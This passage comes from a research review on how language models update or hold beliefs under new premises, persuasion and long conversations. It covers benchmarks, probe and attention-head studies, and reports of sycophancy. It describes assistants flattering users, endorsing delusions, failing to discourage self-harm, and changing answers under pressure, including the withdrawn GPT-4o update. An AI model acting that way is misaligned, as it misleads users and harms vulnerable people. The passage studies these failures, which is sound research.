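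Belief-R's main score averages a model's accuracy on 1,074 questions where the conclusion should change with its accuracy on 670 where it should stay the same. The best of about 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored about 50%, which is what a model would score if it never changed its conclusion. Models that were better at changing their conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them when they should, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

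Many of these models weren't wrong by the AGM postulates. The premise about the library's opening hours contradicts nothing, so Vacuity requires the agent to keep all its beliefs. The models were also asked what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises were true, and it does follow that she will study late. The expected answer came from human annotators, who read an unstated condition into the new premise. Belief-R thus rewards models for picking up what a speaker implies, whereas Park's test penalizes them for reading an implication into a withdrawal. A low score on Belief-R therefore doesn't show whether a model applied strict logic or has a poor grasp of conversation.

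### Outdated memories and corrected premises

Assistants that remember earlier conversations face a related problem, because a user's circumstances may change without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. In half of the scenarios the new information concerns the same fact as the old memory, such as where the user lives, and in the other half it makes the old memory out of date indirectly, as the broken leg does.

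The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked for help that depended on it (such as a commuting plan), and asked a question that took it for granted (such as how to maintain a bicycle the user rides every day). In each cell below, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second is for indirect changes.

| Correct responses | Direct question | Request for help | Question that assumes the old fact |
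|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 71% / 55% | 30% / 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 39% / 23% | 4% / 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 29% / 17% | 2% / 2% |

Gemini had the highest overall average of the ordinary models, at 55.2%. When asked, it could usually tell that a memory was out of date, but it often failed to use that knowledge. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model acknowledges corrected evidence but still bases its answer on the interpretation that the correction should have ruled out. A model that accepts that a user's leg is broken and then plans a week of cycling violates Consistency, because the plan contradicts what it accepted.

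The very low scores in the last column are harder to interpret. A user who asks how to maintain the bicycle "I ride every day" is also making a statement, and it is more recent than the one about the leg. The user knows best how they get to work, so a sensible listener might conclude that the leg has healed. Some of the indirect changes are also uncertain. In one scenario, a scorpion in the user's boot is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be traveling.

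An outdated memory also differs from a withdrawn statement because it was true when the user supplied it. Freund and Lehmann point out that researchers have proposed separate postulates for updating beliefs when the world changes and for correcting mistaken beliefs about a world that hasn't changed. An assistant should stop using the old fact for current advice but still be able to report what used to be true.

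Storing memories in a separate system doesn't solve the problem by itself. When one such system, LightMem, received new information, it found the relevant old memory among its top three results 60.5% of the time, but flagged only 3.3% of those memories for an update. Chao and colleagues built an alternative, CUPMem, that keeps, replaces or retires each related memory as soon as new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But every scenario in the test contains an outdated memory, so the result doesn't show how often CUPMem would discard a valid one.

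*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of how a model could discard too much. A conversation about train travel shouldn't cancel an existing itinerary, though a change of destination might. *PACMI* (2026) tests for discarding both too much and too little with 100 cases, each containing a chain of memories that depend on one another, a related memory that is still valid and two distractors.

Another approach is to keep the record of reasons outside the model, as Doyle's systems did. In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates each message into operations on a map of which claims support which. When someone withdraws a premise, an ordinary program follows the links and flags every conclusion that depended on it, and no others. The researchers prove that this step is exact given the map, but the language model can still record a dependency wrongly or miss one.

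They tried the system on long lists of facts in which later entries replaced 35 to 40% of the earlier ones. When the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form, the system raised five models' accuracy on simple questions from 46–95% to 94–98%. Unlike withdrawing a fact, however, replacing one supplies a new answer. The system also did better than a search-based method on ReviseQA, a logic benchmark that removes premises, but according to Park and colleagues, ReviseQA removes them only when the answer should change. Neither benchmark tests whether the system would keep B.

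## Long conversations, extended reading and assistants in public use

Most of the experiments so far add one statement to a prompt or take one away. But an assistant in daily use may argue with someone for ten rounds or read a whole book, and its answers can then change even though no single sentence caused the change. Geng and colleagues measured such changes in six models from 2025. They asked each model some questions, gave it something to discuss or read, and asked the same questions again with that material still in the prompt.

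In the debates, two models from different families argued opposite sides. In the persuasion runs, one model had ten rounds to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or citing admired people. Both the debates and the persuasion runs used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which were questionable requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. In the reading test, a model summarized a political text of up to 80,000 words, then took sides on 51 survey topics such as gun control. Seven of the texts leaned conservative and seven leaned progressive. In the research test, an agent searched the web for material about the same texts and summarized what it found.

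| Answers changed: stated view / action | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
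| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

The 23.3% for Grok 4's actions after reading is doubtful, because the paper's own results for the 14 texts average 32.5%.

The models' stated views and actions often changed at different rates. After research, GPT-5 changed almost none of its stated views but about a tenth of its actions. Of all the persuasion techniques, citing admired people changed Claude Sonnet 4's stated view least often (15.1%) and its actions most often (43.9%). Some of this difference may come from how the researchers classified actions. In one task, the model has to approve or deny applicants at a border checkpoint. It denied an applicant with missing documents, and the judging model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although the model could have been applying the existing rules without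 wanting stricter ones.

The choice of measure also affects which technique looks strongest. Facts made GPT-5 switch sides most often, but appeals to values moved its 0-to-100 ratings furthest, by 35.6 points on average compared with 29.4 for facts.

The models' stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while their actions kept changing as conversations grew from two rounds to ten. In the reading test, longer excerpts from conservative texts generally changed more answers, up to the maximum of 80,000 tokens. Progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. Geng's team suggest that conservative texts had more effect because the models' first answers leaned progressive, which left more room to shift toward conservative ones.

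The researchers also tested which parts of a text mattered. On a smaller set of ten questions and three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers, and it still did so after they masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 76.7% of its answers, so a small amount of relevant material had nearly the same effect.

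### Whether the answers would have changed anyway

Geng and colleagues don't describe repeating the questions with nothing in between, which they would have needed to do to account for chance. This matters more because they chose safety queries that models disagree about, and a single model's answers to such queries may also vary.

Their significance tests can't distinguish systematic shifts from random variation. They test whether the share of changed answers is above zero, but a share can't be negative, so random variation alone would give a significant result. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the lead author, nevertheless presents the tests as evidence that the shifts are systematic. It also mistakenly says Grok 4 was "trained" on the conservative texts, which were only in the prompt.

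In the same paper, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political views after research, so chance can hardly explain most of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Grok 4 changed 10.8% after research and 27.2% after reading. How much Grok 4 changed also depended on the text. After reading Russell Kirk, Roger Scruton or *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, it changed about half of its answers, and its ratings moved by more than 54 points on average. After Machiavelli's *The Prince*, it changed 15.7% of its answers, and its ratings moved by 10.4 points.

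After reading progressive texts, Grok 4 changed between 13.7% and 27.5% of its answers, but its average rating moved by no more than 1.2 points. The rating score counts movement away from the model's first stance as positive and movement towards it as negative, so a progressive text that weakened Grok's conservative answers and strengthened its progressive ones could produce an average near zero. The net change in its stated views was 15.2 points in the progressive direction, which favors this explanation over random switching.

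The evidence that actions really changed is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 30.0% of its actions on average after conservative texts and 25.7% after progressive ones. After research, the figures were 23.5% and 23.7%. The results would look similar if about a fifth of its actions would have changed on a second attempt anyway. In the persuasion runs, the technique made no significant difference to actions. The growth with the number of rounds is better evidence, because chance variation shouldn't depend on the length of the conversation.

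The paper compares reading with research but has no similar comparison for debate and persuasion. The figures of 54.7% and 72.7% are therefore total rates of change, and the share due to argument is unknown.

### Newer models and better controls

Several experiments from 2026 include the missing controls. *Beyond Sycophancy* tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on moral dilemmas. Some prompts only reminded the model of its earlier answer and others added an argument against it, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the argument. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* compares a neutral "Are you sure?" with a false counter-claim. The neutral question changed 4 to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and the false claim changed 15 to 34%.

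In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no verdicts on code, comments and meals. Each model answered each question ten times on its own and ten times after each of several conversation histories, in which it had already given 5 to 50 verdicts. Repeated answers without a history were 96.9% consistent, but adding a history changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of cases. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50, and the effect was about twice as large on questions where the model had been unsure.

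Even a balanced history, half "yes" and half "no", moved the probability of a verdict by 10.1 percentage points, nearly as much as a history of mostly "no" (11.3 points). Temkit interprets both as shifts towards "no". But both are shifts towards "yes" under the paper's formula, and every kind of history made "yes" more likely in the two models whose token probabilities Temkit measured. In either case, the mere presence of earlier turns can change an answer, and someone who only compared answers before and after those turns would attribute the change to their content.

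Models may also drift towards a position that nobody argued for. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes debates in which models filled in a questionnaire after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had been told to take. When no sides were assigned, Grok 4.1 settled on a more supportive position and Claude Haiku settled slightly below the midpoint. Geng's ratings count a move towards neutral as movement away from the first stance, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the opponent was persuasive.

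Factual questions make it easier to say whether a change was a mistake. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had six older or smaller models read up to four messages arguing for a false answer. After each message, they asked the question again and left that exchange out of the history, so that it couldn't influence later answers. The table shows how often a model avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one:

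| Model | General knowledge | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% |

Larger models weren't reliably harder to persuade. In Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes came immediately after the first message, so we can learn little about long conversations from its results. Asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner.

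A model's response to a first challenge is also a poor guide to its response to a second. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Nemotron 3 Super gave way to a first challenge least often of four models, in 23.6% of cases. After a second challenge containing a counter-argument, it got worse in 31.6% of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 recovered about half the time.

The conversation history also includes the model's own replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a model that carried a setting over from its earlier code into a new method, where the setting caused a bug. In the same paper, models often answered just as well when given much less of the conversation. A model that concedes a point in a debate may also repeat the concession later because it is in the text, whether or not the argument would persuade it again.

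Long exposure changes some answers more than others. In *ContextEcho* (2026), long coding sessions changed the way many models described themselves, but 21 of 22 showed no drift on five simple factual questions, such as the product of 7 and 8. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) finds a similar contrast when users reveal their political side. The regression coefficient for how far GPT's stance followed the user's was 0.79 on abortion and 1.16 on Catalan independence, but 0.01 on climate change and 0.06 on vaccine safety. Most of Geng's questions also had no agreed answer, so the results shouldn't be read as rates at which models abandon facts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* raises the possibility that the shifts reflect a role the model is playing.

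### Assistants that agreed too readily

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become too agreeable. Users had posted examples of it praising bad business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company believed that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

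This account is more informative than users' screenshots because the company could see how it had trained the model, but it doesn't isolate a cause. The update combined several changes, including some involving memory and newer data, and OpenAI said only that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it generally did so. Much of the behavior was also flattery or emotional validation, and a model can praise a bad plan without accepting any false claim.

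The most detailed evidence from real conversations comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a study of transcripts collected from 18 users who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation and gave newer models the original text up to each of the user's messages. GPT-5.1 then judged the new replies for 16 kinds of behavior, such as endorsing a delusion.

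In the sampled transcripts, 86.2% of the original replies were classed as delusional behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%. The researchers had expected a drop because they had picked these conversations for their harmful replies. About a third of the original replies also came from other or unidentified models, so 50.3% is the fairer baseline for newer models. GPT-5.4 did much better, at 15.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, at 64.1%. The scores are approximate, since the judging method agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time.

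Longer histories made some of these behaviors more common. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, even after controlling for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behavior. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning more before answering made little difference.

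These figures don't show how often assistants endorse delusions in ordinary use. The 18 people took part because they had been harmed, and the researchers then chose the worst stretches of their conversations. Estimating the frequency would require a random sample of all conversations, including those in which the assistant corrected the user or no delusion came up. The transcripts also can't show whether a chatbot caused a delusion, strengthened an existing one or merely went along with it. That would require knowing how similar people fared without the chatbot. Lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking, but these allegations don't establish cause either.

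### Assistants that rejected true news

Assistants have also rejected true statements about events after their training. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user who wanted to see *Avatar: The Way of Water* that the film hadn't come out yet, and insisted that the year was 2022. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described trying to convince Google's Gemini 3 that it was 2025. The model called the news articles he supplied fake, but accepted the date once he turned on its search tool.

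These are anecdotes too. People share them because they are funny, and rarely share conversations in which an assistant accepts the date. The anecdotes also don't show why a model refused to accept it. The model may have been too confident in what it had learned, or training it to reject users' false claims may have made it more likely to reject true ones.

An assistant without a search tool may be unable to tell whether a user's claim is true, so it risks believing a false claim or rejecting a true one. For example, a user who reports a real election result may write the same sentence as one who invents a result. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a model was right to update depends on the support it had at the time, not on whether the claim turned out to be true.

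If a developer simply makes an assistant harder to convince, it will accept fewer false claims but also reject more true ones. In a hypothetical example, an assistant accepts 90% of the true claims that contradict its training and 50% of the false ones. After retraining, it accepts 45% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

| Wrong responses per 100 claims (invented figures) | Before retraining | After retraining |
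|---|---|---|
| 20 claims true, 80 false | 2 rejected truths + 40 accepted falsehoods = 42 | 11 + 8 = 19 |
| 80 claims true, 20 false | 8 + 10 = 18 | 44 + 2 = 46 |

The same retraining more than halves the model's errors with users who are mostly mistaken, but more than doubles them with users who are mostly reporting news. A test that contains only false claims would show only the improvement. For example, Huang and colleagues used finetuning to raise GPT-4o mini's resistance to 98.6%, but every persuasive message in their experiment argued for a false answer, so a model that had learned to ignore all messages would have scored just as well.

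*Geometric Parrots* (2026) shows why tests need to measure both how often a model accepts false assertions and how often it rejects true corrections. It tested models on questions about images and subtracted the rate at which answers changed when the prompt contained no assertion. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted false assertions least often, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 accepted false assertions about as rarely and accepted substantially more corrections, so a model can resist false claims and still learn from true ones.

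The tension can also ease when a model has room to reason or access to current information. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how long a reply the model may write. When it can reason at length, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistakes. Reasoning can't supply facts about recent events, so for those the assistant needs a search tool or a reliable statement of the date.

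Measuring stubbornness requires deciding what the model should have believed. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) defines sycophancy as following a user's unsupported answer and stubbornness as keeping the original answer when supplied text supports another. In its tests, the supplied text is deliberately false, so a model that keeps a correct answer counts as stubborn. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model follows a document, but a low stubbornness score doesn't show that the model can recognize when new information is true.

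### Developers' rules for users' claims

Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how a user phrases the question. If a user gives an opinion along with the question, the assistant may acknowledge why someone might hold it, but shouldn't change its own position solely to agree. The assistant can still change its answer in response to good evidence.

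Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with the view of an official body. Claude should also trust a well-established programming tool more than a low-quality website. Claude usually can't check users' claims about themselves, such as being a nurse, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across the whole group. This rule is about what Claude does, so Claude can follow it without deciding whether the particular user is telling the truth.

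The instructions that Anthropic published for its Claude 4 apps in 2025 included the date when Claude's reliable knowledge ended and the winner of the 2024 US presidential election. Anthropic told Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after its knowledge ended if it couldn't verify them. Claude was also to think through a user's correction before agreeing, since users make mistakes too.

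When a model neither confirms nor denies a user's claim, its response resembles the intermediate one in two-level credibility-limited revision, where an agent gives up its old belief without adopting the new one. The model avoids accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, but the user gets no answer, and the model has to recognize that the claim is about something that could have changed since its training. For example, a user who says that Sydney has become Australia's capital might be reporting news, but the claim that it was the capital in 1990 is wrong.

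## Evidence from inside the model

When a long conversation changes a model's answers, researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the model now represents different claims as true or is only playing a role it has been given. They have looked for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network. Because this requires access to those numbers, they have mostly used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. They have also rarely let the models reason before answering.

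### How a probe for factuality works

The largest changes appear in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "Yes" and "No" each correct for half of them. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to give a score, φ, that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, then tested it on the other 10%.

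They summarize the probe's performance on a set of questions with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

If the right answer about sound scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores wrong answers as more factual than right ones. Raising every score equally doesn't change the margin, so some effects of formatting cancel out. The margin isn't a probability, so a fall from 10 to 5 doesn't mean the model is half as confident.

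### Scores that reverse during a conversation

In the "opposite day" test, a user tells the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two sample exchanges follow, in one of which the model says that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin on new science questions shrank after the instruction and became negative over the sample exchanges. A similar probe for ethical questions also reversed.

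Gemma had presumably not come to believe that sound can travel through a vacuum. Lampinen's team suspected that the probe had learned to detect whichever answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one because post-training rewards true answers. So they trained an improved probe on the same questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. To succeed, it had to find a pattern that marked the true answer even when the prompt called for the false one.

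They used this probe to study two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. One was a published conversation with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They put each transcript in Gemma's prompt as if Gemma had given the replies, then asked general questions and questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

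The margin on general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin on the related questions became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Share of Gemma's answers that were right | Empty prompt | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
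| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case because the right answers about consciousness are open to dispute. It also affected answers on other topics. After a conversation in which it had called itself a god, Gemma made many more mistakes about what it was.

The scores changed similarly when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies, the margin moved a long way back towards the right answers but didn't fully recover.

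Text framed as fiction had much less effect than the conversations. The scores hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. Reversals were also weaker in the smaller Gemma 3 12B, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

### A new belief, a new role or a misleading probe

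These reversals have at least three possible explanations. Gemma may have come to believe the claims about chakras by the end of the conversation. It may have adopted a character, with its activations representing what is true for that character. Or the probe may have stopped measuring truth because the pattern it had learned no longer correlated with true answers.

Lampinen and colleagues favor the role explanation, and their best evidence is the argument between two copies. A model playing both parts should switch with each turn, whereas a persuaded model shouldn't change its mind every time the other side speaks.

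Their other results are less decisive. The weak effect of fiction fits the role explanation, because a story gives the model no part to play, but it also fits a change of belief, because a sensible reader doesn't treat a story as evidence about the sun. The match between replayed and live conversations doesn't favor either explanation, because a network computes the same activations from the same text no matter who wrote it. The comparison tests only whether small differences in wording matter.

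Role-play doesn't always reverse a probe's scores. When Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, the probe scored falsehoods the figures would have believed slightly higher than other falsehoods, but their scores still resembled those of false statements. The two teams used different models, probes and questions, so there are several possible explanations for their different results. One is that a conversation full of the model's own claims establishes a role more strongly than a description of a character does.

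There is also good evidence that probes can fail to distinguish true answers from false ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, from definitions to facts within novels. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The researchers then tested the probes on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. The probes had only about a 0.55 chance of ranking a random true answer above a random false one, where guessing would give 0.5. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

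A probe trained on all of these data sets together did well on every one, so the activations still contained information that separated the two kinds of answer, and the narrower probes had missed it. Lampinen's improved probe may have failed for the same reason, since opposite day was the only misleading context in its training data. A probe trained on many conversations like the one about chakras might find a pattern that doesn't reverse.

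Ying's team calls the changed answers "sycophantic lying", which assumes that the model still believed its first answer. But a model that took the doctorate as evidence and revised its view would give the same answers. The combined probe may have learned to detect changed answers, whatever the reason. When the researchers pushed the model's activations along the most general truth direction, its performance got slightly worse, so the model may not use that direction to choose its answers.

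Even an ordinary passage changes the pattern that a probe is meant to detect. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage about it. For each statement, they found a direction from false to true by subtracting the activations that led to the false response from those that led to the true one. They measured the angle between the directions with and without the passage. In the early layers, the two directions were almost at right angles, which means they were nearly unrelated. The angle fell sharply in the middle layers but never reached zero, and it was larger when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge than when the passage agreed with it.

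A probe trained on bare questions may therefore be least reliable when the prompt contradicts what the model knows, which is when researchers most want to use it. The size of this problem is uncertain because the measured direction may partly represent the instruction telling the models which side to take.

### One believer or many speakers

Asking what Gemma believes makes sense only if Gemma has beliefs of its own. Much of the research on editing facts in networks assumes that models have beliefs. Hase and colleagues report that De Cao, Mitchell, Meng and their co-authors argued that an edited model should remain logically consistent. This is reasonable if the model's outputs express a single set of beliefs. Research on lie detectors makes a similar assumption, since a model can lie only if it has a belief to misreport.

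On the opposing account, a model simulates whichever speaker the text suggests. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) lists Janus (2022) and Andreas (2022) among its proponents. Andreas argued that a model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness. They argued that models learn during training to group truthful speakers separately from untruthful ones, and that the kind of speaker a model infers affects how truthful its answers are. Murray Shanahan, who developed the role-play account, is a co-author of Lampinen's paper.

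According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a distinction that allows a view between these positions. A model may merely play a character, or it may have realized one. A simulator could then have stable beliefs as long as it remained in its usual character, the assistant.

The swings in the two-sided argument favor the simulator account. The stability of general facts is also consistent with it, since a person who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't cross a vacuum. Sturgeon's results are a better test, because the historical figures would have accepted the false statements. Those statements still scored as false, so the model seems to retain some information about what is true regardless of who is speaking.

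Sturgeon's team also trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that a figure would have believed from those the figure would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This is limited evidence that the network represents what a character believes separately from what is true, because most pairs of directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary angle between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, compared with 98% for a measure that gives more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary most.

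These results are easiest to explain if the network stores facts that most roles share, also has information about the current speaker, and its answer depends on both. Neither account in its pure form fits all of the results.

### Attention heads that favor recalled or supplied answers

Probes can show that activations contain some information, but not how the network uses it. To study that, researchers look at attention heads. At each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Each layer contains several heads, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block that processes each token separately and does much of the factual recall.

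Suppose a prompt says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then asks for the capital. One attention head may copy from the word "Sydney", which raises the score of "Sydney" as the answer. Another may copy what the MLPs have added at the word "Australia", which raises the score of "Canberra". The network adds up the heads' outputs, so the answer depends on their relative strength.

Yu and colleagues studied conflicts between the prompt and what a model has learned in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), using sentences like "The capital of Poland is London". In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin and colleagues estimated how much each attention head contributed to the recalled answer and to the one supplied in the prompt. They called the top 5% of contributors to the recalled answer "memory heads" and the top 5% for the supplied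 answer "context heads", and found both in the middle and late layers.

Supplied text can also affect the answer earlier, before these heads act. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that when a prompt names its subject in words, early-layer attention to the supplied text suppresses the MLPs that would otherwise recall the stored fact. Blocking this attention shifted the answer strongly towards the stored fact. The model may therefore give the supplied answer partly because it never fully retrieves the stored one.

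Some attention heads make a word more likely because it has already appeared, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) distinguishes heads that do this for many kinds of fact from heads that do it mainly for particular kinds.

### Heads that switch sides

Later work showed that the labels "memory head" and "context head" depend on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from a small Gemma model while it answered questions about capital cities. The prompt contained either one false sentence or a full, persuasive passage making the same false claim. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the supplied answer after a single sentence:

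| Head removed | Change in probability of supplied answer, one sentence | Change in probability of supplied answer, full passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

After one sentence, all four of these heads suppressed the supplied answer, since removing any of them strengthened it. After the passage, the last two promoted the answer instead, since removing either one weakened it.

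A head can switch like this, even though its weights are fixed, because its input comes from earlier layers, which process a passage differently from a sentence. For the same reason, the effects of removing several heads don't add up. When the prompt contained a full passage, the model gave the recalled answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most useful component raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

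Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, asked whether post-training changes which heads matter. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models:

| Share of answers following the false claim | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
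| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models rejected a false sentence on its own far more often than the base models did, but they nearly always accepted the same claim when it appeared in a passage. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning, and only two or three in each model family switched between supporting the prompt's claim and opposing it. Suppressing the five strongest context heads cut the base models' rate of following a false sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points, while removing random heads from the late layers made almost no difference. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing heads act rather than creating a new mechanism.

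This doesn't contradict the finding that heads switch sides, because Pandere's team compared two versions of a model on the same kind of prompt, while Li, Chen and Tong compared two kinds of prompt in the same model.

The shift towards recalled answers isn't universal. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu's experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Post-training made recalled answers 21 percentage points more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, but 13 points less common in Qwen3. A persuasive passage made the supplied answer more likely in all 31 models.

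Small changes to the prompt could affect a model's answers more than post-training did. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of recalled answers by up to 95 percentage points. When the researchers put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia 2.8B's rate of giving the supplied answer rose from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered the rate by as much as 39 points in a Ministral-3 model. A list of the attention heads that matter in one prompt format may therefore be weak evidence about which heads matter in another.

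The timing is more consistent across models. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the network's final step to each layer's activations to see which answer they would produce. In every model family, the recalled and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which fits the location of the heads that Jin and Pandere found.

A model's choice between the context and its own knowledge may also have a simpler control than individual heads. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes models trained to follow an instruction to answer from one source or the other. A single direction in one layer encoded which source the model was using. Changing the activations along that direction could change the source, even in base and assistant versions without this training. The instruction told the models which source to use, so the experiment doesn't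 show that they rely on the same direction when they have to judge a doubtful claim for themselves.

### Adding up prompts and steering

Activation steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers can make one by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompts and steering vectors both change the log odds of a behavior, and that these changes add together.

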